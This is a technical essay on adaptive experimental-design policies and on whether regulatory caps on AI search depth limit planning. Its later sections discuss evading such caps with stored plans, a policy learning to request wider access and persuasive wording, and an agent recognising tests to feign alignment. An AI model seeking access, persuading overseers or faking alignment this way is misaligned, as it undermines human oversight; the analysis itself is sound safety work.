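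Information in bits doesn't meet this condition even in a simple search. Suppose the searcher in the corridor has an error-free receiver that can check a single room. Checking room 1 is worth 0.54 bits at the start, but a full bit once only rooms 1 and 2 remain. The probability that a check is expected to rule out does meet the condition. For room 1, it falls from 0.22 at the start to 0.125 when two rooms remain. With error-free yes/no tests, both measures are highest for the test that splits the remaining probability most evenly. A policy that is greedy about bits therefore makes the same choices as one that is greedy about probability, and the same guarantee applies to both.

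Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, state that the greedy policy needs at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many tests on average as the best policy in campaigns that continue until only one possibility remains. Here p is the prior probability of the least likely possibility. For eight equally likely rooms, the factor is about 3.1. This bound is pessimistic, since halving finds the beacon in three readings, the fewest possible, when the receiver can split the corridor anywhere.

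*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives the same 63% floor when the experimenter chooses all the designs before seeing any results, provided the results are independent given the unknown. For two designs the floor is 75%, and the greedy plan for cutting the line reaches 95%. *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012) gives special cases in which the greedy policy is exactly optimal and examples in which it isn't.

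The context test breaks the condition because it makes other tests more useful. In the clear version of the task, a disease test is worth 0.33 bits while the context is unknown, and a full bit once the context test has shown that its block is active. Counting the probability ruled out doesn't solve this problem, because the policy's target is the disease alone, not the combination of disease and context. If the target were the combination, the context test would be worth 1.58 bits immediately, and a greedy policy would choose it first.

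Golovin, Krause and Ray constructed a similar example in 2010 to show how large the loss can be. The aim is to identify a class of possibilities, and each class comes in two versions. One test reveals the version. It gives no information about the class, but it makes a set of tests usable that each halve the remaining classes. The alternative is to check the classes one at a time. With 32 classes, a policy that starts with the version test identifies the class in six tests. A greedy policy, which picks each test for its immediate information about the class, never runs the version test and needs about 16.5 tests on average. With 1,024 classes, starting with the version test takes 11 tests, while the greedy policy averages about 512.

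They fixed this by changing the score and keeping the policy greedy. Their EC² algorithm considers every pair of possibilities from different classes and scores a test by the number of pairs in which it rules out at least one member. With 32 classes, the version test does this for 75% of the pairs, while checking one class does it for about 9% on average. A greedy policy using this score therefore chooses the version test first without looking ahead. This means that choosing a preparatory test is evidence of look-ahead only if the score used to reward the policy gave that test no immediate credit.

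Golovin and Krause also point out that their condition doesn't directly cover problems in which an experiment changes the thing under study. Building an instrument, as in Hassoon and Dredze's examples, is one such case, so the 63% floor can't be relied on there.

### What it means to find no difference

If policies trained with K = 1 and K = 5 perform equally well, the K = 5 policy may be greedy, perhaps because training failed to find anything better. Or it may be able to look ahead, but looking ahead doesn't improve results on the task. In a task where halving works well, the second explanation is at least as likely as the first. It may also explain why JADAI's performance dropped so little with a window of five.

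The 63% guarantee is a worst-case limit, so a task can satisfy its condition and still leave up to 37% of the achievable benefit for a far-sighted policy to gain. Interpreting a null result therefore requires knowing the actual gap between the exact greedy policy and the best policy. If that gap is large and the K = 5 policy captures none of it, that is good evidence that the policy doesn't look ahead on that task, though it may on another.

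### A test protocol

These steps combine the exact comparison with the matched training runs. They assume the tester can train policies, not just run a finished one.

1. Choose a task small enough to solve exactly, in which some preparatory experiment pays off later. Calculate the total EIG of the exact greedy policy and of the best policy. If the gap is smaller than the likely error in the results, choose another task.
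2. Calculate the immediate value of the preparatory experiment under the score that training will use. It should be zero, or clearly below that of the best alternative.
3. Train policies with K = 1, K = 2 and longer horizons, with at least five seeds for each. Keep the network, starting histories and number of updates the same, and set the discount factor close to 1. A larger K also means more simulated experiments per update, so train some K = 1 policies for longer to check that the extra simulation isn't what helps.
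4. Compare the K = 1 policies with the exact greedy policy. If they fall well short, fix the training before interpreting any difference between horizons.
5. At the histories each policy reaches, record how much immediate EIG it gives up compared with the exact greedy choice. Record its total EIG as well. A far-sighted policy should give up something early and finish with a higher total than the exact greedy policy.
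6. Report the information gained after every experiment, not just at the end, and show each seed separately. Look for the crossing that appeared in Cube-NM, where the far-sighted policy started behind and then overtook.
7. Repeat the runs with the result of the preparatory experiment supplied for free at the start. A policy that wanted the result should now skip the experiment. If it doesn't, it may have learned a fixed opening move.
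8. Lengthen the preparation to two steps, then three, and retrain each time. With K-step credit and no critic, training can directly reward the first step of a chain only if the chain has at most K − 1 preparatory steps. The longest chain that a policy reliably starts is an estimate of how far ahead its training taught it to look.

A tester who has only a finished network can do much less. A network like DAD's works only on the problem it was trained for, so the tester can't try it on Cube-NM. The tester can still run it in the network's own simulator and carry out the fifth and sixth steps, using the most accurate greedy calculation available for the problem. If the network gives up immediate information and ends with more information than an accurate greedy policy, it looks ahead. If it doesn't, the tester has learned only that it behaved greedily in those simulated campaigns.

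## Running the policy and revising it during a campaign

A design policy learns from simulated outcomes, but in a real campaign the outcomes come from people or instruments and can differ from anything in its training simulations. The operator can leave the policy unchanged, give it extra information, retrain it partway through, or add a planner that runs during the campaign.

### From the history to the next design

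A trained policy like DAD's runs as it did in training, but with fixed weights. The operator carries out each design the policy returns and adds the real outcome to the history. For a new participant or a new search, the operator starts again with an empty history and the same weights.

A trained policy can choose designs quickly enough for some experiments where re-optimising them online is too slow. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, which trains DAD policies for simulated physical and biological systems, includes a case with 10 milliseconds between samples. A conventional method that re-optimised the designs online took about 1 millisecond per step at first but about 13 by the end, too slow to keep up. The policy network took about 24 microseconds at every step. In a drug-dosing simulation from the same paper, the policy gives every patient the same first infusion, then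 resumes dosing sooner for patients who clear the drug quickly.

DAD's network returns only designs, so the operator has to compute the posterior separately:

p(θ | h_T) ∝ p(θ) × p(y₁ | θ, ξ₁) × … × p(y_T | θ, ξ_T)

The policy doesn't appear in this formula. Poorly chosen designs leave more uncertainty than necessary, but they don't bias the posterior if the prior and likelihood are right.

Importance sampling is a simple way to approximate the posterior. It draws many possible values of the unknown from the prior and weights each by the probability of the complete history given that value. In the earlier corridor example, after the two "left" readings, the first two rooms each get 44% of the total weight.

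Finding good fits among draws from the prior gets harder as a campaign becomes more informative. A campaign that yields 11 nats narrows the possibilities to roughly one part in 60,000 of the prior, so 20,000 draws may include no good fit, and the operator needs a slower method. DAD's short design times don't include this work, but the operator can do it after the last experiment, when no participant is waiting.

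Some systems also train a network to analyze the data. ALINE and JADAI return an approximate posterior, and Rossa and colleagues train a second network that returns the final decision. To compare their method with policies that lack such a network, they run each trained policy and then work out the best decision from the histories it produces.

### Campaigns longer or shorter than in training

Foster and colleagues trained their source-finding network for 30 measurements, but it still beat its rivals in campaigns of other lengths. The number 30 influenced the weights only through the length of the simulated campaigns, and the network has no setting for it that an operator could change. The network receives no count of the experiments remaining, so it opens with the same design whether the operator plans 5 measurements or 50.

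Ending a campaign early therefore doesn't make the policy less far-sighted. In the line-cutting example, a policy trained for two cuts but stopped after one would have given up 0.08 bits for a second cut that never happened.

In longer runs, the network received histories longer than any it had trained on, and it still did well. This suggests that its strategy of spreading out and then measuring near strong signals suits many campaign lengths. However, the comparison didn't include networks trained for those other lengths, so it doesn't show how much the mismatch reduced performance. Some loss is likely, because JADAI scored lower after 10 measurements when it had trained only on campaigns of 30.

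Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Step-DAD*, tested a larger mismatch. They trained a network to choose 20 questions about immediate and delayed rewards, then ran it for 40. From question 17 onwards, it gained about 1.0 nats at most, while a version retrained after questions 8 and 16 gained at least 4.2. These figures are averages over only 16 simulated campaigns. The extra length explains only part of the gap, because retraining also helped a great deal in 20-question campaigns.

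### When the prior or the model is wrong

A network learns from its training prior where to measure. Hedman and colleagues trained a source-finding network on one prior and tested it on sources drawn from other priors. As the test prior moved further from the training prior, the information the network gathered fell to essentially zero.

They scored the campaigns using the correct new prior, so the loss came from where the network took its measurements, not from faulty analysis. In this problem, a source ten units away raises the signal only a tenth above background. This changes the logarithm of the reading by about 0.1, well below the noise's standard deviation of 0.5. An operator who discovers the mistake after the campaign can correct the prior and recompute the posterior, but the readings still contain almost no information about the source.

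The likelihood can also be wrong. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) studies an experimenter who fits a straight line to noisy data from the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x². Standard Bayesian adaptive design did worse in this case than a rule that also favoured representative inputs.

If x can range from 0 to 4, the two ends are the most informative places to measure the slope under a straight-line model. The curve has a height of 1 at both ends, so the experimenter would confidently fit a flat line, even though the true height at x = 2 is 3. This study didn't use trained policies, but they can fail in the same way. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025) points out that when the model is wrong, a trained policy also encounters test data from a different distribution than its training data.

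An operator can look for these errors by comparing the model's predictions with the results. Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) did this in *Active Inference with People*, halfway through two live experiments with trivia questions. Before each answer, they recorded the model's probability that the participant would get the question right. They then sorted the predictions into eight equal ranges and compared the average prediction in each range with the proportion of correct answers. Both models matched the data well, although the first was slightly underconfident and the second fitted a little less closely.

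DAD's network makes no predictions, so an operator who wants this check has to compute the posterior during the campaign. The check also needs a lot of data, since thirty results spread over eight ranges show very little. It therefore works best when many campaigns use the same model. The check tests the model only at the designs the policy selects. In the straight-line example, the predictions at both ends would look excellent however long the campaign ran. Adding a few random or evenly spread designs would reveal the curve.

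Repeating an experiment can expose some errors without a posterior. Two readings from the same spot should agree 82% of the time if the corridor receiver errs one time in ten, but only 58% if it errs three times in ten.

### Choosing how much to compute during the campaign

Three newer methods let the operator use information that wasn't available in training. IMBUE, from *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, takes this information as an extra input. Step-DAD retrains the network during the campaign. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced COPEx, which plans before every experiment. The table orders these methods and DAD by how much optimisation happens during the campaign. The times come from different tasks and computers, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

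| Method | What it optimises during the campaign | Example of time taken |
|---|---|---|
| DAD | Nothing | 0.047 s for 30 designs |
| IMBUE | Nothing | 0.075 s for 15 designs |
| Step-DAD | The network's weights, at one or a few chosen points | About a minute per pause |
| COPEx | A tree of possible designs, before every experiment | 19 s in a budgeted survey |

### IMBUE: new knowledge without retraining

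Experimenters often know something about a new case before they start. A clinician may know roughly how quickly a patient clears a drug, or a psychologist may have results from earlier participants. DAD, RL-BOED and ALINE have no input for such knowledge. Adding the earlier results to the history as though they belonged to the current campaign can do serious damage.

*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* measures the damage on the CES task. "Relevant" data come from simulated people with similar preferences, and "irrelevant" data from people chosen at random. The scores are lower bounds on total EIG in nats.

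| Method | No earlier data | 1 relevant person | 5 relevant people | 1 irrelevant person | 5 irrelevant people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 11.52 | 7.38 | 5.16 | 7.37 | 5.40 |
| RL-BOED | 14.34 | 4.54 | 2.56 | 4.74 | 2.84 |
| ALINE | 13.37 | 13.27 | 13.07 | 11.10 | 10.16 |
| IMBUE | 13.46 | 13.63 | 13.93 | 13.42 | 13.14 |

Random questions gain 9.05 nats, and DAD and RL-BOED did worse than that when even one relevant person's answers were added to their histories. The relevance of the added answers made little difference, which suggests that these networks failed mainly because the histories were so unlike those in training. With five earlier people, for example, a network trained on campaigns of ten questions starts with 50 answers in its history. For ALINE, the content mattered much more, and irrelevant answers caused most of the harm.

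IMBUE keeps outside knowledge separate from the current campaign's history. The operator can supply a prior for each parameter as a histogram, and the network compresses each earlier campaign into a single summary. A filter then compares each histogram or summary with the results so far, gives it a score between 0 and 1, and excludes it from the next decision if the score is 0.5 or lower. Before the first result, the filter has nothing to compare them with, so it excludes them all and the first design uses no outside knowledge.

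During training, the network receives a mixture of reliable and misleading information. The true parameters are known in simulation, so the simulator can label each item as reliable or misleading, and the filter learns from these labels. A real campaign has no such labels, so the filter has to classify items from the results alone.

Most of the improvement seems to come from this training and the separate input, not from the filter. With five irrelevant people, IMBUE scored 13.14 with the filter and 12.97 without it, a difference within the margin of error. But an operator may be able to use the filter's scores as a warning that a prior is misleading. In the search for two sources, the scores for accurate, confident priors settled near 1, while those for misleading priors started in the middle and fell towards 0 as measurements came in. The filter is less reliable in the first few rounds,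 when outside knowledge would help most.

IMBUE assumes that the experiment stays within the family it was trained on, so it doesn't solve the problem of a wrong likelihood. Its priors also describe each parameter separately, so an operator can't specify that two sources are probably close together without specifying where they are.

### Step-DAD: pausing to retrain

Step-DAD changes the policy itself. A network trained in advance has to cope with every history that might arise, but partway through a campaign the operator needs good decisions for only one. The procedure is:

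1. Train a DAD network for the whole campaign of T experiments.
2. Use it for the first τ experiments.
3. Pause and compute the posterior from the results so far.
4. Continue training the network on simulated versions of the remaining T − τ experiments, with unknowns drawn from the posterior instead of the prior.
5. Use the retrained network for the rest of the campaign, pausing again if there is time.

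For example, after two "left" readings in the corridor, 88% of the simulated campaigns would have the beacon in one of the first two rooms, compared with 25% in the original training.

Hedman and colleagues justify the pause by splitting the total EIG in two:

total EIG(π) = EIG of experiments 1 to τ + E[ EIG of experiments τ + 1 to T, given h_τ ]

Once the operator has reached a given history, the first term is fixed, and the best policy for the remaining experiments depends only on that history and the model. Retraining maximises the information from all the remaining experiments together, so the new policy can still plan ahead. If T = 10 and the operator pauses after six experiments, training the seventh design takes account of the three after it.

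The retraining objective is sPCE again, but with rivals drawn from the posterior.

The table shows the total EIG in nats, as lower and upper bounds, when Step-DAD pauses once.

| Task | Pause after | Extra updates | DAD | Step-DAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source, T = 10 | 6 | 2,500 | 7.04–7.09 | 7.76–7.77 |
| Delayed rewards, T = 20 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.78–4.81 | 6.71–6.72 |
| CES, T = 10 | 5 | 10,000 | 10.18–11.48 | 13.88–14.62 |

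The Step-DAD figures come from only 16 simulated campaigns per task, because each campaign needs its own retraining, but the gains on all three tasks are much larger than their standard errors. On the delayed-rewards task, this DAD network was slightly weaker than the original DAD network, but Step-DAD outperformed both.

The CES result is less impressive than it looks. Ratings cluster at the ends of the scale, which makes DAD hard to train, and a greedy method gained about 13.3 nats with a standard error of almost 1. Hedman and colleagues also tried a fixed list of five questions followed by a second list chosen after seeing the answers, which gained at least 13.0 nats. On this task, most of the benefit over DAD seems to come from stopping once to look at the data.

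In the search for one source, pausing to revise the policy after the first measurement gained almost nothing, while pausing after the eighth gained the most. The operator needs enough results for an informative posterior and enough remaining experiments to use it. More pauses helped at first, but the benefit then levelled off.

About a minute of retraining was enough for a clear improvement in this task. Retraining can also make up for a short initial training. A network with 10,000 initial updates and 2,500 more during the campaign did at least as well as one with 50,000 initial updates, provided the pause for retraining came after the fourth measurement or later. But every campaign needs its own 2,500 extra updates, and after 16 campaigns these add up to the 40,000 saved initially. Counting only updates, the shorter initial training therefore makes more sense for a few expensive experiments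 than for a survey of thousands of people.

Step-DAD also gathered more information than DAD at every level of prior shift that Hedman and colleagues tested. This shows robustness to a poor prior, but retraining does not correct a wrong model, because it uses the same likelihood as before. An experimenter who fits a straight line to a curve would train the network to measure the line even more precisely.

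### COPEx: planning before every experiment

Sometimes the constraints on a campaign change after training. A vehicle may be able to move its sensor only a short distance between readings, or a laboratory may have a smaller budget than expected. If the policy picks designs from a list, the operator can delete the forbidden ones. But the policy will still choose as if every design will be available at the next step, and the campaign will produce histories unlike those in training.

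Guo and colleagues deal with this by planning during the campaign. In advance, they train an ALINE policy and a posterior network that quickly updates beliefs about the unknown. Before each real experiment, COPEx builds a tree of possible futures. It starts with a candidate next design, simulates one or more outcomes, adds a follow-up design for each outcome, and continues to a chosen depth. It then adjusts all the designs in the tree together to maximise the estimated information, subject to the movement limit and remaining budget. The operator runs only the first design and discards the rest of the tree, and COPEx plans again from the actual result.

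The depth setting, H, is the number of experiments simulated after the next one, so the search depth is H + 1. At H = 0 the planner is greedy. With two simulated outcomes per experiment, a tree with H = 3 contains 15 designs and one with H = 5 contains 63. The optimisation starts from ALINE's choices. In one test, a single tree that started from ALINE's designs did better than ten that started from random designs, and took much less time.

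Guo and colleagues tested COPEx on a version of CES in which changing the baskets from one question to the next uses up a budget. Changing one quantity by 30 and another by 10 uses 40 units, and the survey ends when the budget runs out. The table shows the information gained in nats, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Budget of 100 | Budget of 150 | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALINE | 4.46 ± 0.21 | 5.70 ± 0.24 | 0.07 s |
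| RL-BOED | 4.93 ± 0.26 | 4.98 ± 0.27 | 0.002 s |
| COPEx, H = 0 | 5.26 ± 0.39 | 6.12 ± 0.45 | 10 s |
| COPEx, H = 1 | 7.03 ± 0.55 | 7.47 ± 0.55 | 19 s |
| COPEx, H = 3 | 6.36 ± 0.59 | 6.94 ± 0.54 | 29 s |

The comparison between H = 0 and H = 1 is good evidence for the value of looking ahead, because both versions use the same networks and constraints. The comparison with ALINE and RL-BOED is less informative because neither was trained under a budget, so their scores don't show how well a policy trained for this budget would do.

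Looking further ahead didn't help, and Guo and colleagues suggest this is because errors in the posterior network build up as the tree gets deeper. This is plausible, but the confidence intervals for H = 1 and H = 3 overlap, so the apparent decline may be due to chance. When movement was limited in a search for a signal source, the information gained generally rose until H reached 2 or 3 and then levelled off, while the runtime kept growing exponentially. COPEx's advantage over ALINE was largest when the movement limit was tightest.

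The benefit of planning also depended on how early the budget began to restrict choices. In tests of learning an unknown function, planning ahead clearly helped when the budget allowed about 10 measurements. With about 20, the greedy version did equally well because the budget restricted only the last few choices.

A campaign that uses a trained policy can therefore still involve planning. In COPEx, the policy supplies the starting points for an explicit search, and a cap on search depth would restrict that kind of search.

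### Campaigns with real participants

The results above for DAD, IMBUE, Step-DAD and COPEx all come from simulations, including those for surveys and drug dosing. Gautheron and colleagues ran their adaptive quizzes with 200 people recruited online, but they chose each question with a calculation during the experiment, not with a trained policy.

Their first quiz measured general knowledge with up to 15 questions. The probability of a correct answer depended on the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty, both initially unknown. After each answer, the program updated its estimates and picked the question with the highest EIG, stopping when no question had an EIG above 0.04 nats. Participants answered 9.9 questions on average.

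Gautheron and colleagues checked what the shorter quiz missed by replaying the method on recorded answers from people who had answered all 15 questions. The adaptive version used 9.6 questions on average and gained 0.76 nats of information about each person's ability, compared with 0.79 from the full quiz. Asking the same number of questions at random gained less. The evidence for the method's accuracy comes from this replay, and the live experiment shows that the method is fast enough to use with people.

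The program also learned how hard the questions were as more people took part. Early participants answered nearly all 15, and later ones needed fewer. A DAD network that starts every participant with an empty history would not learn the difficulties this way. The operator would have to measure them before training, or use a system such as IMBUE that takes earlier participants' data as input. Learning during the experiment also tends to give later participants more accurate results, so Gautheron and colleagues advise measuring the difficulties beforehand when a test has consequences for the people who take it.

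They suggest DAD for harder problems, where their approximations would be too slow for a live experiment. In their second quiz, they wanted to find the question that best separated people with and without a college education. They didn't need DAD for this because the model was simple enough to update exactly after every answer.

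## What a limit on planning at decision time restricts

A cap on search depth limits how many future experiments a system may simulate before it picks the next design. COPEx could comply by building smaller trees. But a developer could also do the planning beforehand and store the results, and the system would behave as it would have without the cap.

### Storing a plan in advance

For the searcher with three readings, a crude receiver, and an error-free one that may be wired backwards, a planner has to simulate all three readings to discover that she should start by testing the wiring. The whole strategy then fits on a card with seven instructions: one for the first reading, two for the second (one for each possible result so far), and four for the third. Anyone who follows the card makes the planner's far-sighted choices without simulating anything.

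The same argument works for any planner. Let P_D(h) be the design that a planner with search depth D picks after history h, and let S be a set of histories. A stored policy f reproduces the planner on S if

f(h) = P_D(h) for every h in S

Looking up f(h) takes no search, whatever D was. A policy with a search depth of zero can therefore produce any pattern of choices over S that a planner can, so a cap on search depth doesn't limit which behaviours are possible.

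The argument assumes that the planner's choice depends only on the history. If it also depends on something else, such as the remaining budget, the stored policy needs that as an input too. Someone also has to compute the stored policy's entries. With yes/no outcomes and a deterministic planner, a campaign of T experiments needs 2^T − 1 entries, which is 1,023 for ten experiments and about a billion for 30.

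When readings are continuous, no table can list every possible history, but a network can interpolate between the histories it was trained on. DAD's small network for the two-source problem shows that a far-sighted strategy can be compact, but it does not show that every planner's strategy would fit in a network of that size.

Some AI agents may routinely store plans. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) describes agents with a slow system that plans and a fast one that acts on habit. After the slow system solves a problem, the agent retrains the fast one to handle similar problems without planning, which frees the slow one for harder reasoning. A limit on each search would not necessarily limit such an agent's foresight, because each search can build on what the agent learned from earlier ones.

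### Applying a cap of one

The table applies a cap of one to five systems. AR-BED is the language-model policy that Kriz and colleagues trained.

| System | Search depth | Training horizon for the first design | Under a cap of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy loop | 1 | None, because it isn't trained | Allowed |
| DAD, 30 measurements | 0 | 29 | Allowed |
| Step-DAD, 10 measurements, retrained after 6 | 0, or 4 during the pause if retraining counts as search | 9 | Depends on whether retraining counts |
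| COPEx with H = 1 | 2 | None for the planner, unclear for the ALINE policy that supplies its starting points | Prohibited |
| AR-BED with K = 2 | 0, if reasoning in text doesn't count | 1 | Allowed, if reasoning in text doesn't count |

The cap allows DAD's network, even though training adjusted its first measurement to benefit 29 later ones. It prohibits COPEx, which considers only one experiment beyond the next. Lowering the cap to zero would make this mismatch worse, because it would also prohibit the greedy loop, the only system in the table that never gives up information now to gain more later.

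COPEx's developers could also get around the cap by cutting the tree to a single experiment and using a value function like Huan and Marzouk's to still account for the rest of the campaign.

Step-DAD is harder to classify because it simulates the remaining experiments partway through a campaign but uses the simulations to adjust the policy's weights, not to pick a design directly. If a rule exempted this as training, an operator could retrain before every experiment, and the system would revise its strategy for the rest of the campaign each time, much as a planner does. To prevent this, a rule would have to count all simulation done after the campaign begins, whether or not it changes the weights.

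Systems can instead be classified by which rewards they give weight to. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted AI agents, calls an agent "time-limited myopic" if it gives no weight to future rewards. Such an agent never accepts a lower reward now to make a later task easier. The greedy loop is myopic by this standard, while DAD's policy isn't, and this distinction is closer to the one a safety rule needs. But the standard concerns a system's objective, which a cap on search doesn't change.

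### An invented example: asking for a better instrument

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory is trying to identify a sample that could be any of 64 equally likely compounds, and it has time for two steps. An ordinary test splits the remaining candidates in half, so it yields 1 bit. The laboratory can instead use the first step to request wider access to instruments. The request yields 0 bits, but it lets the next test split the candidates into eight equal groups, which yields 3 bits.

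| Plan | Information after one step | Information after two steps | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary tests | 1 bit | 2 bits | 16 |
| Request, then better test | 0 bits | 3 bits | 8 |

A planner with a search depth of two makes the request because its total is 3, compared with 2 for the ordinary test. Under a cap of one, it compares only the first-step values, 0 and 1, and runs the ordinary test. Optimizing a one-step objective never leads to the request, whether this happens during the campaign or during training. But a policy trained on simulated two-step campaigns can make the request first without any search, so the cap changes the planner's choice and has no effect on the trained policy.

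With a discount factor of γ, the request is worth 3γ and the ordinary test is worth 1 + γ, so the request is worth more only if γ is above 0.5.

The request is an enabling action, meaning its value lies in what it makes possible later. The information objective alone can lead a selector to choose it, without a goal of gaining power, if the simulator contains the request and models its effect on later tests.

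A network can't request access if that request isn't among its possible outputs, however long its training horizon. An inspector who wants to know whether a policy might seek access should therefore check the simulator's list of actions and their effects as well as the horizon.

The simulator also has to model how people respond. Suppose they grant the request with probability p, and the laboratory runs an ordinary test if they refuse. The request then leads to 1 + 2p bits on average, so it beats two ordinary tests only if p is above one half. If the policy could choose how to word the request, and the simulator modelled the effect of the wording on p, training would favour persuasive wording. A cap on search depth wouldn't prevent this, because the policy would learn the wording before the campaign began.

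### What the cap does prevent

The storage argument applies only to histories and actions that someone included when preparing the policy. A cap on search still prevents a system from working out new plans during a campaign, and this restriction could improve safety.

Suppose the laboratory in the example unexpectedly gains a second way to get access, through a partner institution. A planner with an updated model could immediately look for a chain of steps that uses it. A network with a fixed list of outputs couldn't, because none of them corresponds to the new route. People would have to add the option and retrain the network, which would give them a chance to review the change.

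Guo and colleagues built COPEx to overcome this inflexibility, but a safety engineer might see it as an advantage.

However, a frozen policy still returns a design in unfamiliar situations, based on whatever its training happens to imply. The failures described earlier, such as taking uninformative measurements after a change in the prior, were failures of competence and involved no new strategy for gaining access or resources. A more capable policy might remain competent in unfamiliar situations, and then freezing its weights would offer less protection.

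Kriz and colleagues found some competence of this kind in AR-BED. They trained it on animals with K = 1, then tested it on plants, celebrities and countries. It solved more games than the untrained model in every category. A version trained to ask questions without reasoning first did worse than the untrained model on plants, but better on celebrities and countries. Letting the untrained model reason before each question lowered its solve rate in all four categories.

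The broad improvement therefore came from training the model's reasoning, not from either training or reasoning alone. Because K = 1 rewards only the next question, this result is evidence that skill at asking questions carries over to new subjects, but not that foresight does. The result still weakens the case for relying on frozen weights, because a language model can apply what it has learned to subjects its training simulator never covered.

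### Inspecting the simulator and the objective

Another argument for the cap is that people can inspect a policy's training simulator before anyone uses the policy. DAD's simulator for the two-source problem consists of a prior, a signal formula and a noise model. An inspector could quickly confirm that it contains no instruments to acquire and no people to persuade. The inspector could also run the trained network through millions of simulated campaigns, knowing that the same weights will choose the real designs.

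In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that tests are unlikely to reveal dangerous tendencies in sufficiently capable long-term planners. In a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy podcast, Michael Cohen explains that an advanced agent could recognise a test and pretend to be aligned until people deploy it. This is much less of a concern for DAD's small network, which receives only designs and readings. If the simulator is accurate, nothing in the network's input distinguishes a simulated campaign from a real one.

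AR-BED's simulator is harder to inspect because the probabilities of the answers come from GPT-5. Its list of 200 animals is easy to read, though, and an inspector could still predict some problems from the list alone. For example, Kriz and colleagues trained one version on 100 mammals and then told it to guess animals in general. "Is it a mammal?" is a good question about animals as a whole, but it was worth almost nothing during training because the answer was always yes. On animals that weren't mammals, this version did worse than the untrained model.

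But the simulator accounts for only part of what a language model can do. AR-BED started from Gemma, which had broad knowledge from earlier training on text, and it can output any question that can be put into words. Even if the simulator left out requests for instrument access, AR-BED could still make one, unlike a network with a fixed list of outputs.

Explicit planners are also easier to inspect in one respect. A planner like COPEx can save its tree, so an auditor can see which later experiments it considered before choosing the next one. DAD's weights contain no comparable record. A cap that led developers to replace planners with trained networks could therefore make long-range strategies harder to detect while doing little to reduce them.

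Defenders of the cap can also point out that a design policy's objective rewards only information about the modelled unknown, and does not directly reward money, influence or survival. Cohen and colleagues worry that agents rewarded in the real world have an incentive to take people out of the loop, because people can withhold those rewards. A frozen DAD policy was scored in simulation and receives no reward during a real campaign, so there is no reward for people to withhold.

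As the access example shows, though, a narrow objective can still favour a broad capability if that capability provides information. The objective used in the last stage of training also doesn't fully describe a language model, which may have other tendencies from earlier stages.

Cohen has also proposed limiting which rewards count toward an agent's objective without limiting how many steps it simulates. In the interview on the Center for AI Policy podcast, Cohen describes Boxed Myopic AI, an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and whose objective counts only rewards received before the door opens. It could plan as well as its abilities allowed, but effects outside the room would come too late to earn it any reward. The drawback is that such an agent can't interact quickly with the wider economy.

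### Counting search when a model reasons in words

AR-BED writes out its reasoning before it produces each question or test. Kriz and colleagues want this reasoning to cover which explanations remain plausible, how different results would separate them, and which further experiments those results might enable. Considering further experiments is a form of looking ahead, even though the model runs no simulator.

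An inspector can't get a reliable search depth by counting the experiments mentioned in a model's text. Suppose a model writes, "If the context test is positive, I can use the second group of tests." Under a strict reading of search depth, this would count as simulating two experiments, but the depth would be zero if only calls to a simulator counted. The model might also mention three later tests without estimating the value of any, or consider later tests without writing them down.

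Some language-model systems are easier to classify. CA-BED, which Kriz and colleagues mention, plans over a tree of possible conversations, and an inspector could count the levels of that tree, as with COPEx. But a cap that applied to CA-BED and not to free-form reasoning would give developers a reason to move the planning into ordinary text.

A regulator could instead limit the amount of computation per decision. Osogami considers this option and finds several problems. The computation needed for reasoning varies widely between models, and some models are designed to use little. It is also unclear what counts as one run when an agent can store results for later use or pass them to another agent. The stored-plan argument is an extreme case of this, because the heavy computation may have finished long before the decision.

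Osogami proposes limiting the number of actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement, however the agent was built. An agent could take up to T such actions in a row only after experience had shown that sequences of up to T − 1 have very low risk. This rule would treat DAD and COPEx alike. It could require human involvement between the request for access and the better test, even if neither system did any search.

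It can fail because the person may see nothing wrong with the request. Osogami argues that individually harmless actions can add up to a dangerous sequence, so a reviewer who considers each action alone could approve every step. Frequent reviews would also cancel out much of the benefit of a fast policy.

### How legal definitions would classify design policies

A law would need a definition that captures these distinctions. Cohen and colleagues propose barring developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". Their definition, as read out by the host of the Center for AI Policy podcast, covers an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

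COPEx clearly produces plans and ranks those with higher expected information above the others. It is less clear whether its horizon is long, because the definition doesn't specify a number of steps or a length of time. Two experiments might take two seconds or two years. Even a greedy loop could have a long horizon in calendar time if its next experiment were a five-year clinical trial.

DAD's trained network returns one design at a time and calculates no expected benefits, so on a narrow reading it isn't a planning algorithm. Its training procedure fits the definition much better, because a policy is a plan for responding to every possible result, and training adjusts the network towards policies with a higher expected total benefit over the campaign. Whether DAD counts as a planning algorithm therefore depends on whether "algorithm" means only the trained network or also includes its training.

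Cohen's comments in the interview support the broader reading. Cohen calls reinforcement learning agents with long horizons the central example of the category, because training optimises them for competence at long-term goals. Such an agent can act without searching, as RL-BOED's policy does. But LawZero's short profile *Michael Cohen* describes a concern with algorithms that "explicitly plan over the long term" using a learned model of the world. A law with that wording might not cover a trained policy that neither plans explicitly nor uses a model during the campaign. Drafters could cover both cases by referring to systems designed or trained to choose actions for their long-term effects.

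The capability requirement would exempt today's small design networks in any case. In the interview, Cohen suggests training compute as a crude measure of capability. Osogami notes that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The network's size and the number of simulated campaigns give a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ operations for training DAD's two-source network, about ten billion times fewer.

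Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate humans, on the grounds that they wouldn't pursue radically superhuman activities however good the imitation became. The exemption would have to specify whom or what the system imitates, because a network that learns by imitating a planner could acquire the planner's abilities.

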